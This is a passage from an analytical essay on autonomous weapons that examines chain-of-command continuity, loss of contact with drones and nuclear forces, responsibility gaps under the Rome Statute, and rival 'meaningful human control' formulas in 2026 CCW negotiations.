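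Command-based arguments are about protecting the authority that gives the orders, whereas dignity-based arguments are about protecting the person attacked. The use of a weapon can meet the requirements of command and still violate the dignity of the people it kills. Suppose a hijacker seizes an airliner with 150 passengers and heads for Frankfurt. After consulting the affected federal states, the whole cabinet orders an automatic air-defence battery to destroy the aircraft if it ignores warnings and crosses a line ten kilometres from the city. The battery cannot change the target or move the line, and the minister can cancel the order until the last second. The right body has decided, the order has passed down an unbroken chain and the weapon stays within its limits. But it kills the innocent passengers, which the 2006 judgment forbids.

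Conversely, the government could lose command of the same battery without anyone's dignity being violated, for example if the battery shot down an empty drone that nobody had authorised it to attack.

A fighter pilot who carried out the cabinet's order would violate the passengers' dignity just as the battery does. The judgment therefore does not establish the further claim, made by many critics of autonomous weapons, that killing by machine is worse than killing by a human. These critics argue that software which selects a person from sensor data treats that person as an object, even if he is an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot. The German ruling offers them limited support, because the court found no dignity objection to shooting down an aircraft carrying only attackers, since they could have stopped at any time, and because the case concerned deployments outside a state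 of war.

Heller (2023), a legal scholar, objects that such criticism assumes human soldiers perceive accurately and understand rationally. Ordinary weapons also make the claim harder to defend, since a gunner who shells a trench from twenty kilometres away does not consider the men in it as individuals either. The dignity argument is more persuasive at close range, where a soldier can see an enemy and may choose to spare him even though the law permits the shot. An autonomous weapon removes that chance of mercy, but also the risk that a frightened or vengeful soldier will shoot someone he should have spared.

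The two kinds of protection also differ in who can waive them. An American president can reroute the chain of command, and British ministers have twice bypassed the convention on consulting Parliament, but no cabinet can waive the passengers' rights on their behalf. Defenders of the German law suggested that people who board a plane consent to the state shooting it down, but the Federal Constitutional Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".

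## Continuity of the chain of command: authority, contact and responsibility

The Defence Ethics Committee also objects to fully autonomous weapons because they would "break the chain of command", and it treats continuity in that chain as a separate principle. It does not say what counts as a break. Continuity could mean that every use of force traces back to a valid order (unbroken authority), that commanders can still see, change or stop what a weapon is doing (unbroken contact), or that a person will answer for the result (unbroken responsibility).

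Authority, contact and responsibility usually go together when a pilot is in the cockpit, but they can separate even without AI. A gunner who fires an artillery shell on a valid order has authority and bears responsibility, but nobody can call the shell back. A drone operator who attacks a village on a personal impulse has contact but no authority. Autonomous weapons create many more such cases, so a government can keep its promise of continuity in one sense and break it in another.

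### Authority: the lieutenant and the munition

French doctrine defines delegation of authority as the act by which a commander assigns "to a lower commander a clearly determined part of his authority". The lower commander receives a power to decide and the duties that come with it, since the French Defence Code obliges soldiers to obey their superiors and makes them responsible for carrying out their missions. The lower commander can also give orders of his own, whereas a weapon only receives tasks. A munition that picks one lorry out of a column has executed a task without creating a new order. For the same reason, the committee would not let one munition give another a mission outside the original limits unless the chain of command approves.

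This distinction prevents a misuse of subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest competent level. The committee keeps the principle for partially autonomous weapons but applies it only to people, so software does not count as the lowest competent level even if it is closest to the target and reacts fastest. The committee also expects some pressure to move decisions up the chain of command, because senior officers may want more control over weapons this complex. A general who can watch every drone's video can also take over decisions that belong to a captain. Authority remains unbroken when he does, but too much contact has weakened subsidiarity.

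Delegation also depends on reports. A colonel who gives a lieutenant freedom to act can restrict it later, but only if he learns what the lieutenant has done. The committee therefore counts reporting, with situation assessment, among the duties that command may not give up, and it discusses reporting again in its 2025 opinion. This duty is hard to fulfil when a munition destroys itself and its camera on impact, because the officer who launched it can report little more than the launch and the resulting smoke.

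The committee's guidelines allow only the chain of command to change the targets of a mission in progress, so a lieutenant's discretion preserves the chain in a way that a machine's does not. Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a river crossing until dusk so that no reinforcements reach the enemy in the next town. The order mentions armoured vehicles, but in the afternoon enemy infantry arrive in ordinary lorries. The lieutenant attacks them and radios the captain, who would have been furious if he had let them pass. On another day the captain gives a loitering munition the same crossing, the same hours and the category "armoured vehicles", and the software extends the category to lorries. The result is the same, but only the lieutenant had the authority to attack the lorries.

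Legal status explains only part of the difference between the lieutenant and a program. The lieutenant holds a rank, and the law treats the decisions he makes within it as the army's. A state could pass a law giving a program's output the same effect, but we would still want to know whether it should.

It seems more important that the lieutenant knows what the order is for. He was at the crossing to stop reinforcements, and lorries full of infantry are reinforcements. Armies train officers to act on an order's purpose rather than only its wording. But this is a difference in ability, and a program that processes the whole operation order might infer its purpose correctly more often than a tired lieutenant. If understanding were all that mattered, a machine's discretion would stop breaking the chain of command once the machine understood orders well enough.

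Even then, nobody at the crossing would have taken on the duties that go with authority. The lieutenant owes the captain a report, may not carry out an unlawful order, and knows that he will have to explain himself if the lorries turn out to hold refugees. The captain can therefore leave his orders open, sharing the decision with a second person bound by the same law. When he launches the munition, he is the only person deciding, so if the software does something he did not foresee, no person has decided on it.

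A lieutenant who dies at the crossing never explains his last attack, but the attack still had authority because he was under a duty when he made the decision. A later hearing would only have enforced that duty. A munition's log would help an inquiry and may be far more complete than a survivor's memory. But if nobody can interpret the patterns the software relied on, investigators could have every number it produced and still not find a reason for attacking the lorries.

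If this is right, a commander has to foresee more when he assigns a task than when he delegates authority, so a munition should have tighter limits than a lieutenant, even if the munition is better at recognising targets.

It also follows that a valid order is not enough. The captain could get round the problem of the lorries by telling the munition to attack anything that moves, and every strike would then trace back to him. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a similar attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Somebody chose that field, so authority was formally intact, and the attack may well have been lawful if only enemy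 soldiers were there. But with an order that broad, the quality of the human decision is limited by the commander's knowledge of who is in the field.

### Contact: the jammed drone

Suppose a captain launches a drone at 14:00 to attack military fuel lorries on a six-kilometre stretch of road behind enemy lines. The drone can fly for 60 minutes and needs 20 of them to get home. Intelligence officers have told the captain that the enemy has closed the road to civilians until 15:00. At 14:15 the enemy jams the radio link. The drone can abort, continue or wait.

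Aborting looks safest because the drone flies home or destroys itself, so it makes no attack that command cannot see. But this rule gives every enemy unit with a jammer an easy defence against the drones that follow it. Debris from a drone that destroys itself over a town can also hurt the people below.

If the drone continues, it resembles a shell in that the order is valid and the drone is still inside its area and hours. But a shell lands within a minute or two, whereas this drone may attack 45 minutes after anyone last saw the road. Suppose the enemy has a 2 per cent chance of reopening the road in each minute. The captain's information then has a 98 per cent chance of still being correct after one minute, about 60 per cent after 25 minutes and about 40 per cent after 45. If the road does reopen at 14:30 and the captain hears of it at 14:35, he will want to cancel the attack, and humanitarian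 law would require him to if he could. His order would still fully authorise an attack at 14:40, even though he would no longer want to give it.

The drone can wait for the link to return only until 14:40, because if it turns for home any later it will not get there. The captain therefore needs another rule, which again must say whether the drone aborts or continues if the link is still down at 14:40. While the drone waits, his information about the road becomes more out of date.

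None of these rules breaks the chain of authority if the captain chose it before launch. Read literally, the French guideline that only the chain of command may cancel a mission would forbid the drone to turn back by itself, which can't be the intention. It makes more sense to say that the captain cancelled the mission in advance, on the condition that the link failed. A drone whose software weighed the value of the lorries against the age of its information would break the chain, unless he had approved how it weighed them. Since he can't intervene after 14:15, he must meet nearly all of his legal duty to take precautions when he chooses the rule.

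The commander should choose to abort on loss of contact where civilians may enter the area, and can more safely choose to continue when the drone is seconds from impact or the target is a warship far from other shipping. Self-defence can reverse the choice, because a ship's gun that stopped firing whenever it lost contact with the bridge would let incoming missiles through. The committee lists constant communication and self-destruction on loss of contact as possible ways to let humans take control, but does not insist on either for every weapon. Its idea of continuity therefore seems to require unbroken authority, but contact only where someone may need to intervene.

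Designers can also deal with jamming by leaving out the radio. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine documented them as the first civilians killed by a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The following details come from a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras in the drones but no antennas for reaching an operator. A small Nvidia computer held terrain images for navigation and code that, according to experts, showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise. The experts believe an operator programs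 the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it selects a final target such as the propane tanks.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. If the account is correct, that drone had no link to its Russian operators, so Ukrainian jammers could not cut it off and the operators could not call it back. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and that its remains killed the three. An operator with a video link might have had time to steer it over the wall, but without the link nobody could try. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that after a strike of this kind it is impossible to check what the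 drone detected, so the attackers also lose the report that would give them reason to stop using it.

### Nuclear weapons and the loss of contact

A nuclear first strike could kill a country's leaders and destroy their communications in the same hour, so nuclear planners have had to decide in advance what their forces should do if they lose contact with those leaders. The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), called their problem the "always/never dilemma". Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate leaders order their use, and must never go off otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. An electronic lock that opens only with a code from higher command stops a rogue crew, but it also disables the weapon if the people with the code die before they send it. If the crew has the code, it can still use the weapon after the leaders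 die, but it can also start a war without their orders.

Leaders can keep authority unbroken when contact fails by delegating it in advance. Eisenhower authorized military commanders to launch if an attack left no time to reach the President, and a British prime minister's sealed letters serve a similar purpose in a submarine. But the leader then decides without knowing anything about the crisis in which others will carry out the decision, and more people can launch. Their discretion resembles the lieutenant's at the crossing, except that nobody can correct it afterwards.

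The Soviet Union built a partly automatic solution called Perimeter. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with people who worked on the system, it entered service in 1985, and Soviet leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost communication with the General Staff in Moscow, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If they decided to launch, rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Designers had considered a fully automatic version without the officers, but the Soviet leadership did not adopt it.

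A drone may abort its attack when the enemy jams it, but in Perimeter loss of contact helps to authorise an attack. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, thought it made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation would not feel they had to launch on a doubtful warning. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on the sensors and communications not failing together in a crisis, and on what the officers in the bunker do when they have no other information. They could refuse to launch, but they could hardly check whether the system was right.

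A false alarm on 26 September 1983 showed how much one officer's judgement can matter. The Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* (Malvisi, 2026) recounts that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, refused to confirm the attack to his superiors, although protocol required it. He judged the report to be false because he expected a genuine attack to involve hundreds or thousands of missiles.

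Petrov's case complicates the idea of continuity because, on a strict view, he interrupted the chain by not passing up what protocol required. A direct link from the satellites to the General Staff would have kept perfect contact but delivered a false report. If reporting is meant to let superiors decide well, Petrov did his duty better than he would have by following protocol. But an officer who wrongly dismissed a real attack would have used the same discretion, so the case supports having a competent person in the chain without showing that such a person will usually be right.

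### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments' accounts of the meeting affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes this as a joint statement that AI systems should not have authority to launch them. The commitment was political, with no treaty or means of inspection. It covers only the final decision, so either country could build its own Perimeter and still comply, as long as officers in a bunker decided whether to launch. Both countries could also use AI to produce the warnings and intelligence on which those officers would rely.

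An incident from the recent war with Iran shows why that matters. Keating retells a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship they believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo in an intelligence report that was "entirely false". Aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought the error had almost started a war. Humans were making every decision. How the analyst used AI is not public, so we can't tell how much of the error was the software's.

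Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had reached an agreement on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three different descriptions he gave of it: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

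A rule that humans must be involved in any military decision would cover a munition's selection of a lorry as its target, but a rule limited to launching major operations would hardly affect autonomous weapons, because humans launch the operation and the weapons act afterwards. "Involved" is also a weak standard, since the Russian unit that attacked Zaporizhzhia met it by programming the drones and launching them.

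China's official account does not confirm any of Bessent's versions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This was Xi's own statement about AI in general, and the account mentions no military agreement. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent, as Reuters quotes him, refers to nuclear weapons. In 2024 both governments described the same commitment, whereas only one American minister has vouched for the Shenzhen agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Wider rules also seem unlikely to follow, since Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global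 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The two countries had made more practical arrangements in September. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. If a drone crosses a border without orders, a call from the government that operates it might prevent retaliation. But the caller has to know that nobody gave the order, so the channel will be of little use to a government that has lost contact with its weapons.

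### Responsibility: is there a gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame for a war crime. His premise was that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, which he thought was the least we owe the people we kill. He then considered who that could be when an autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared. The programmers may have warned the army that the system would sometimes attack the wrong target, and the more it learns for itself, the less they can predict or control it. The commander gave an order, but the order did not determine whom the weapon would attack. The machine can't be responsible in any useful sense, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

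He compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear the blame themselves. His argument works only if these weapons fall into a similar middle zone, and this assumption is its weak point. The Defence Ethics Committee denies that the zone exists, since the committee leaves all the responsibility with people. On this view, a commander who uses a weapon he can't predict is to blame for using it, as he would be for releasing poison gas without checking the wind.

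This reply works when the commander knew or should have known of the danger, but it does not cover a case in which everyone took proper care and the weapon still killed the wrong people. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that there may then be nobody to blame, but don't think this makes the weapon wrong. Engineers build bridges to a tolerable risk of collapse, and if they meet that standard, we do not blame anyone when a bridge falls. Similar accidents already happen in war, as when a missile's guidance fin jams and it hits a house.

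The comparison with bridges is less reassuring than it looks. The people at risk from a bridge generally also use it and have some say in the standard through their government, whereas the villagers near an enemy road have no say in how often a munition may mistake a milk lorry for a target. Replacing a soldier with a munition can also turn killings for which someone might have been to blame into accidents. Sparrow's argument identifies a real drawback here, but the drawback may be acceptable if there are far fewer deaths, so the argument does not seem to justify never using such weapons.

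### What the Rome Statute requires

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, defines responsibility more narrowly. Article 25 covers individuals who commit a crime, order it or help with it. Article 30 requires them to have acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the 2014 appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's judges said that the quoted phrase means virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough. Under Article 32, an honest mistake of fact excludes guilt if it removes the required intent or knowledge.

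Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control, even if they only should have known about the crimes, when they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Convicting the person who used the weapon generally requires proof of more than carelessness. But Article 28 applies only if someone else committed a crime, and a munition can't commit one because it has no intent. The Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, which is an obstacle for lawyers who would like to treat autonomous weapons as subordinates.

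### One mistaken strike

Suppose, in the example of the captain's drone, that the road stayed closed, the captain's rule was that the drone should continue after jamming, and his colonel had approved the targets, area, hours and rule. At 14:50 the drone destroys a milk tanker that a farmer has driven onto the road from a track, killing him and two passengers. The drone never left its limits, so it acted as a partially autonomous weapon within what command permitted, and authority is unbroken from the government to the explosion.

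| Person | What they knew | What they could foresee | Position under the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The training images included few civilian tankers, as the documentation stated | Occasional confusion between tankers | Did not knowingly assist a crime |
| Test official | The software took a civilian tanker for a military one in one test out of 200, a figure printed in the manual | A similar error rate in good weather, perhaps a worse one in dust | Did not knowingly assist a crime |
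| Intelligence officer | Two reliable sources said the road was closed | A driver might ignore the closure | Did not intend or know of an attack on civilians |
| Colonel | The error rate and the closure | A small risk to a civilian driver | Gave the order, but without the necessary intent or knowledge |
| Captain | The order, the error rate, the closure and the loss of contact | The same small risk, growing as the information aged | Launched the drone, but without the necessary intent or knowledge |

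Three people died because several small risks coincided, and on these facts nobody is criminally liable under the Rome Statute. The colonel and the captain meant to hit military lorries, and the farmer's death was far from certain. Article 28 does not make the colonel liable either, because the captain committed no crime. The two officers probably took adequate precautions, so there may not even have been a breach of humanitarian law.

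A small change in the facts could change the answer. If the captain had seen a line of refugees on the video at 14:10, while the link still worked, and had deliberately let the attack go ahead, he could be guilty of a war crime. The colonel could also be liable under Article 28 if he knew or should have known about it and did nothing. If the test official had instead hidden a far worse error rate, the two officers would still be innocent of a war crime, because they had every reason to believe the information they acted on. The official would have no ethical defence, but it would be difficult to prove that he intended attacks on civilians.

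National law can close part of this gap. The French Penal Code, which the committee reprints, punishes some negligence, even by people who contributed only indirectly to the harm. They are liable if they deliberately broke a specific duty of care set by law, or exposed others to a particularly serious risk they must have known about. The test official could be liable on this basis, though a court would also have to consider the special protection that French law gives soldiers who use force lawfully abroad. Nobody in the original case would be liable under these rules.

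Repeated use creates a problem that neither law handles well. Suppose one attack in 200 hits a civilian vehicle. The commander can sincerely expect any single attack to hit a military one. Over 500 attacks, if the errors are independent, there is a 92 per cent chance of at least one such mistake, and two or three are expected on average. A general who orders the campaign is therefore almost certain that his forces will kill civilians, though he can't say in which attack. Criminal courts judge particular attacks, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that any one of them was virtually certain to hit a civilian vehicle. The general's knowledge bears more on whether he should have ordered the campaign with this weapon, and on whether he did anything after the first reports of civilian deaths.

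The committee insists on human responsibility "in all circumstances". If this means criminal liability, the milk tanker is a counterexample. But French military rules also give commanders full responsibility for the orders they issue, and an army can remove a colonel, or require him to explain himself, without finding him guilty of anything. This is probably the kind of responsibility the committee can guarantee. The committee asks the ministry to map in advance what each person is responsible for, from design to use, and admits that the map can't predict what a court would decide. A map would make it harder for the engineer, the official and the colonel to blame one another. Investigators could also use it to find out whom to ask about the missing images of civilian tankers, but it can't make anyone guilty if they all behaved reasonably.

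Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the Zaporizhzhia strike exposes the same weakness in criminal law. "Who intended those deaths?" he asks, because the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. He is right that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution for deaths he could not foresee while his drone was out of contact. But choosing a category does not remove intent. Artillery crews rarely know whom they will hit either, and deliberately attacking a civilian object can be a war crime even if nobody meant to kill the people beside it. Prosecutors would therefore have to establish whether the petrol station was supplying Ukrainian forces in a way that made it a military target, and what the people who programmed the drone knew about it. If it was plainly civilian, the person who entered its location into the drone has a much weaker defence than the captain in the milk tanker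 case.

For deaths that nobody intended, he wants enforceable duties on states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. He criticises the latest draft text in the UN talks for assigning the companies no liability. The International Criminal Court can try only individual people, while French law also allows criminal cases against companies, though not against the state. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) has proposed a law of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual is at fault. The farmer's family could then claim compensation without proving that the captain was a criminal, and the government that chose to accept one error in 200 would have to pay.

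## Meaningful human control and its rival formulas

In the milk tanker case, the chain of authority from the government to the explosion was unbroken, but for the last 35 minutes nobody could influence the drone. Outside France, many people in the debate would say the strike lacked "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the group replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what it counted as control. The group asked for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

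In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), written for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two cases they expected nearly everyone to reject: a machine applying force with no human control, and a person pressing a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without knowing what is going on. If the person in the second case isn't really in control, then control requires more than a human's involvement, and "meaningful" is a placeholder for whatever else it requires. Diplomats who otherwise disagreed could all use the phrase because each could define that requirement differently.

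### Filling the blank

In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Moyes proposed that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the result they want, and enough time to judge and intervene. Someone should also be accountable.

Understanding comes first. Suppose an officer launches a munition that homes in on radar signals. He believes that it attacks only air-defence radars, and nobody has told him that the radar at a nearby airport transmits a similar signal. He has put the airport at risk without choosing to.

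Predictability is harder to define, because a weapon can behave predictably and still have unpredictable effects. A landmine does the same thing every time someone steps on it, but the soldier who buries it doesn't know who that will be or in what year. The user therefore has to be able to predict the weapon's effects in a particular place over a particular period, which a reliable mechanism alone can't guarantee.

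Even an officer with perfect understanding can run out of time to decide. A warship that detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, has 50 seconds before impact. One officer can perhaps judge one missile in that time. If ten arrive together, he has five seconds for each, and approving the shots one by one would be a formality. He makes the real decision earlier, when he switches the gun to automatic and still has time to check for airliners.

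The power to intervene matters most when a lot can change after launch, so it matters far more for a munition that searches a valley for two hours than for an artillery shell. The conditions can therefore partly replace one another, because the shorter and more predictable the attack, the less it matters that nobody can stop it. But there is no agreed way to weigh one condition against another, so two people can accept all of them and still disagree about the same weapon.

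Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), warned against setting a standard that ordinary weapons would fail. Bomber crews in the Second World War consciously decided to release every bomb, yet many fell miles from their targets. A strict reading of Moyes's list would condemn those raids, perhaps rightly, but the problem with them had nothing to do with autonomy.

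### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers a more exact definition. It adapts John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions if those actions come from a process of their own that responds to reasons, even if they could not have acted otherwise. Applied to weapons, the theory gives two conditions for meaningful human control.

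The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher because it threatens his troops, and the crew climbs out and surrenders. The reason for the attack has largely gone, and there is now a strong reason against it. A munition that recognises only the outline of a launcher will still attack, so it fails the tracking condition. If the munition can detect the surrender, or if an operator is watching and can call off the attack, the system as a whole may meet the condition.

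The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. For example, an engineer might know exactly when the software confuses a bus with a launcher but think she has built a demonstration model. The captain who uses it in war might accept full responsibility but have had only an afternoon's training. Tracing fails in this case because neither person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects.

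This account allows more autonomy than most campaigners would. Neither condition requires a human to approve each target or be able to stop an attack, and a machine could increase human control if it detected surrendering soldiers more reliably than a tired operator did. Its weakness is that the conditions are hard to test. An engineer can measure how often software recognises a white flag, but nobody knows how to measure whether it responds properly to the reasons that make an attack disproportionate, since commanders themselves have no formula for judging proportionality.

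### The official wordings

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". Pentagon Directive 3000.09 instead requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, American officials explained why they preferred judgement to control. An operator might control every function of a weapon but approve its suggestions by reflex, and so exercise hardly any judgement. A commander may also exercise judgement with less control, by thinking hard about where and when to launch a munition that then finds its own target. The argument is good, but the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much judgement is enough. The directive may also change. 谭 (2026) writes in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's Xinhua agency, that President Trump in June 2026 ordered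 the directive updated within 90 days, and that no new version had appeared by late September.

Britain's defence ministry, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or just setting its operating limits beforehand. "Involvement" is the weakest of the nouns in the rival formulas, because it covers even a person who only presses a button when a computer prompts them. The British wording seems to forbid no weapon that the American wording allows.

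The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but it relies much more on specific bans. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it is being used for a military purpose such as carrying troops, and a munition with the bus on its target list may not detect that the soldiers have got off and schoolchildren have got on.

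States have been trying to agree on wording of their own under the CCW, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts' *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to secure it: states should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit their targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and make sure that the weapons can't significantly change their own mission parameters without human intervention.

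The text that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 requires less. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, the United States and Russia forced the group to drop several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. 谭 adds from the same investigation that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session on the last day, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The delegates' speeches support much of this. At a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, all of which the July 2026 draft had required, according to the ICRC. Austria complained of "fundamental changes" that a few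 delegations had brought at the last minute. The American delegate called the result a collective success and said that the group had simply needed more time on some issues.

The text does define the weapons under discussion. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave his reading of the definition just before adoption, in a session transcribed by the United Nations. On his reading, it covers any system capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. A missile falls outside the definition if officers choose a particular tank formation and fire the missile at it, but inside if they set it to attack any tank it finds.

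Delegates have also reordered the central requirement as "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer grammatically modifies "control". Italy said this control may be direct or indirect, and Turkey stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control. France still reads the text as affirming that humans exercise control.

The table applies the formulas to three cases. The verdicts are interpretations, since none of these wordings comes with a list of approved weapons.

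| Formula | A munition hunts rocket launchers for two hours and nobody can recall it | A munition hunts enemy soldiers in a closed military area | An officer approves every target by reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as Moyes describes it | Probably forbidden | Depends on the limits and the power to intervene | Forbidden |
| American "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Allowed if the commander judged the launch carefully | Allowed on the same condition | Forbidden |
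| British "context-appropriate" involvement | Allowed within tight limits | Allowed within tight limits | Unclear |
| Red Cross proposals | Doubtful | Forbidden | Outside the proposed bans |
| CCW text of September 2026 | Probably allowed | Allowed if humanitarian law is respected | Outside the definition |

The last column is surprising. The Red Cross wants the strictest rules, but they apply to weapons that select targets without human intervention, so they don't cover a case where an officer intervenes by clicking "approve". The American wording is permissive about weapons that select targets on their own, but it gives a clear reason to object to that officer.

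### Command beside control

The French question of who holds authority over a weapon matters little in these formulas. They define control by whether a person's decisions have any effect on the weapon, whoever that person is.

An accident in South Africa shows that officers can have command without control. In October 2007, during an army exercise at Lohatla, a computerised anti-aircraft gun swung off its line of fire and shot into the neighbouring gun positions, killing nine soldiers. The exercise had proper orders and the responsible officers were present, but for a few seconds they had no control over the gun. The army blamed a broken mechanical part, so the case involves no machine "decision".

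Control without proper command occurred in Russia on 24 June 2023, when the mercenaries of the Wagner Group marched towards Moscow and shot down several Russian military aircraft, killing about a dozen airmen. Nothing suggests that their air-defence crews misunderstood their missiles or were unable to hold fire. They obeyed their own leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, in a mutiny against the state that had armed them. The crews could meet Moyes's conditions of understanding, time and predictability, and plenty of people could be held responsible under a tracing test. Someone who cared only about control would have to rely on the law on mutiny or murder to object.

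The two ideas also lead to different judgments about a weapon that adds to its own target list while an operator watches, ready to stop it. Someone who judges by control might accept the weapon, because a person understands what it is doing and can prevent it. The Defence Ethics Committee would not, unless the chain of command had approved the new targets, because it does not treat an operator's failure to intervene as an order. But the committee can accept a jammed drone that continues under a valid order, which Moyes's conditions would put in doubt.

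Sensible rules would require both. *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (Cottier, 2023), a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, describes a proposal by a group of European states to treat as unlawful any weapon "operating completely outside any human control and a responsible chain of command". The "and" is ambiguous. If a weapon must lack both to be unlawful, the proposal forbids almost nothing that an army would want to buy, since any army can produce a signed order as evidence of a chain of command. If lacking either one is enough, it would forbid much more, perhaps including the drone that hit the milk tanker.

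### The Review Conference of November 2026

The September text went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to turn it into a binding treaty quickly. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol that year. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The coalition's own headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes all 98 as supporters.

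The CCW decides by consensus, so the support of 98 of its 128 parties was not enough to adopt the proposal. The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued, as it had in September, that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Turkey had also said in September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and India had asked for more time to deliberate.

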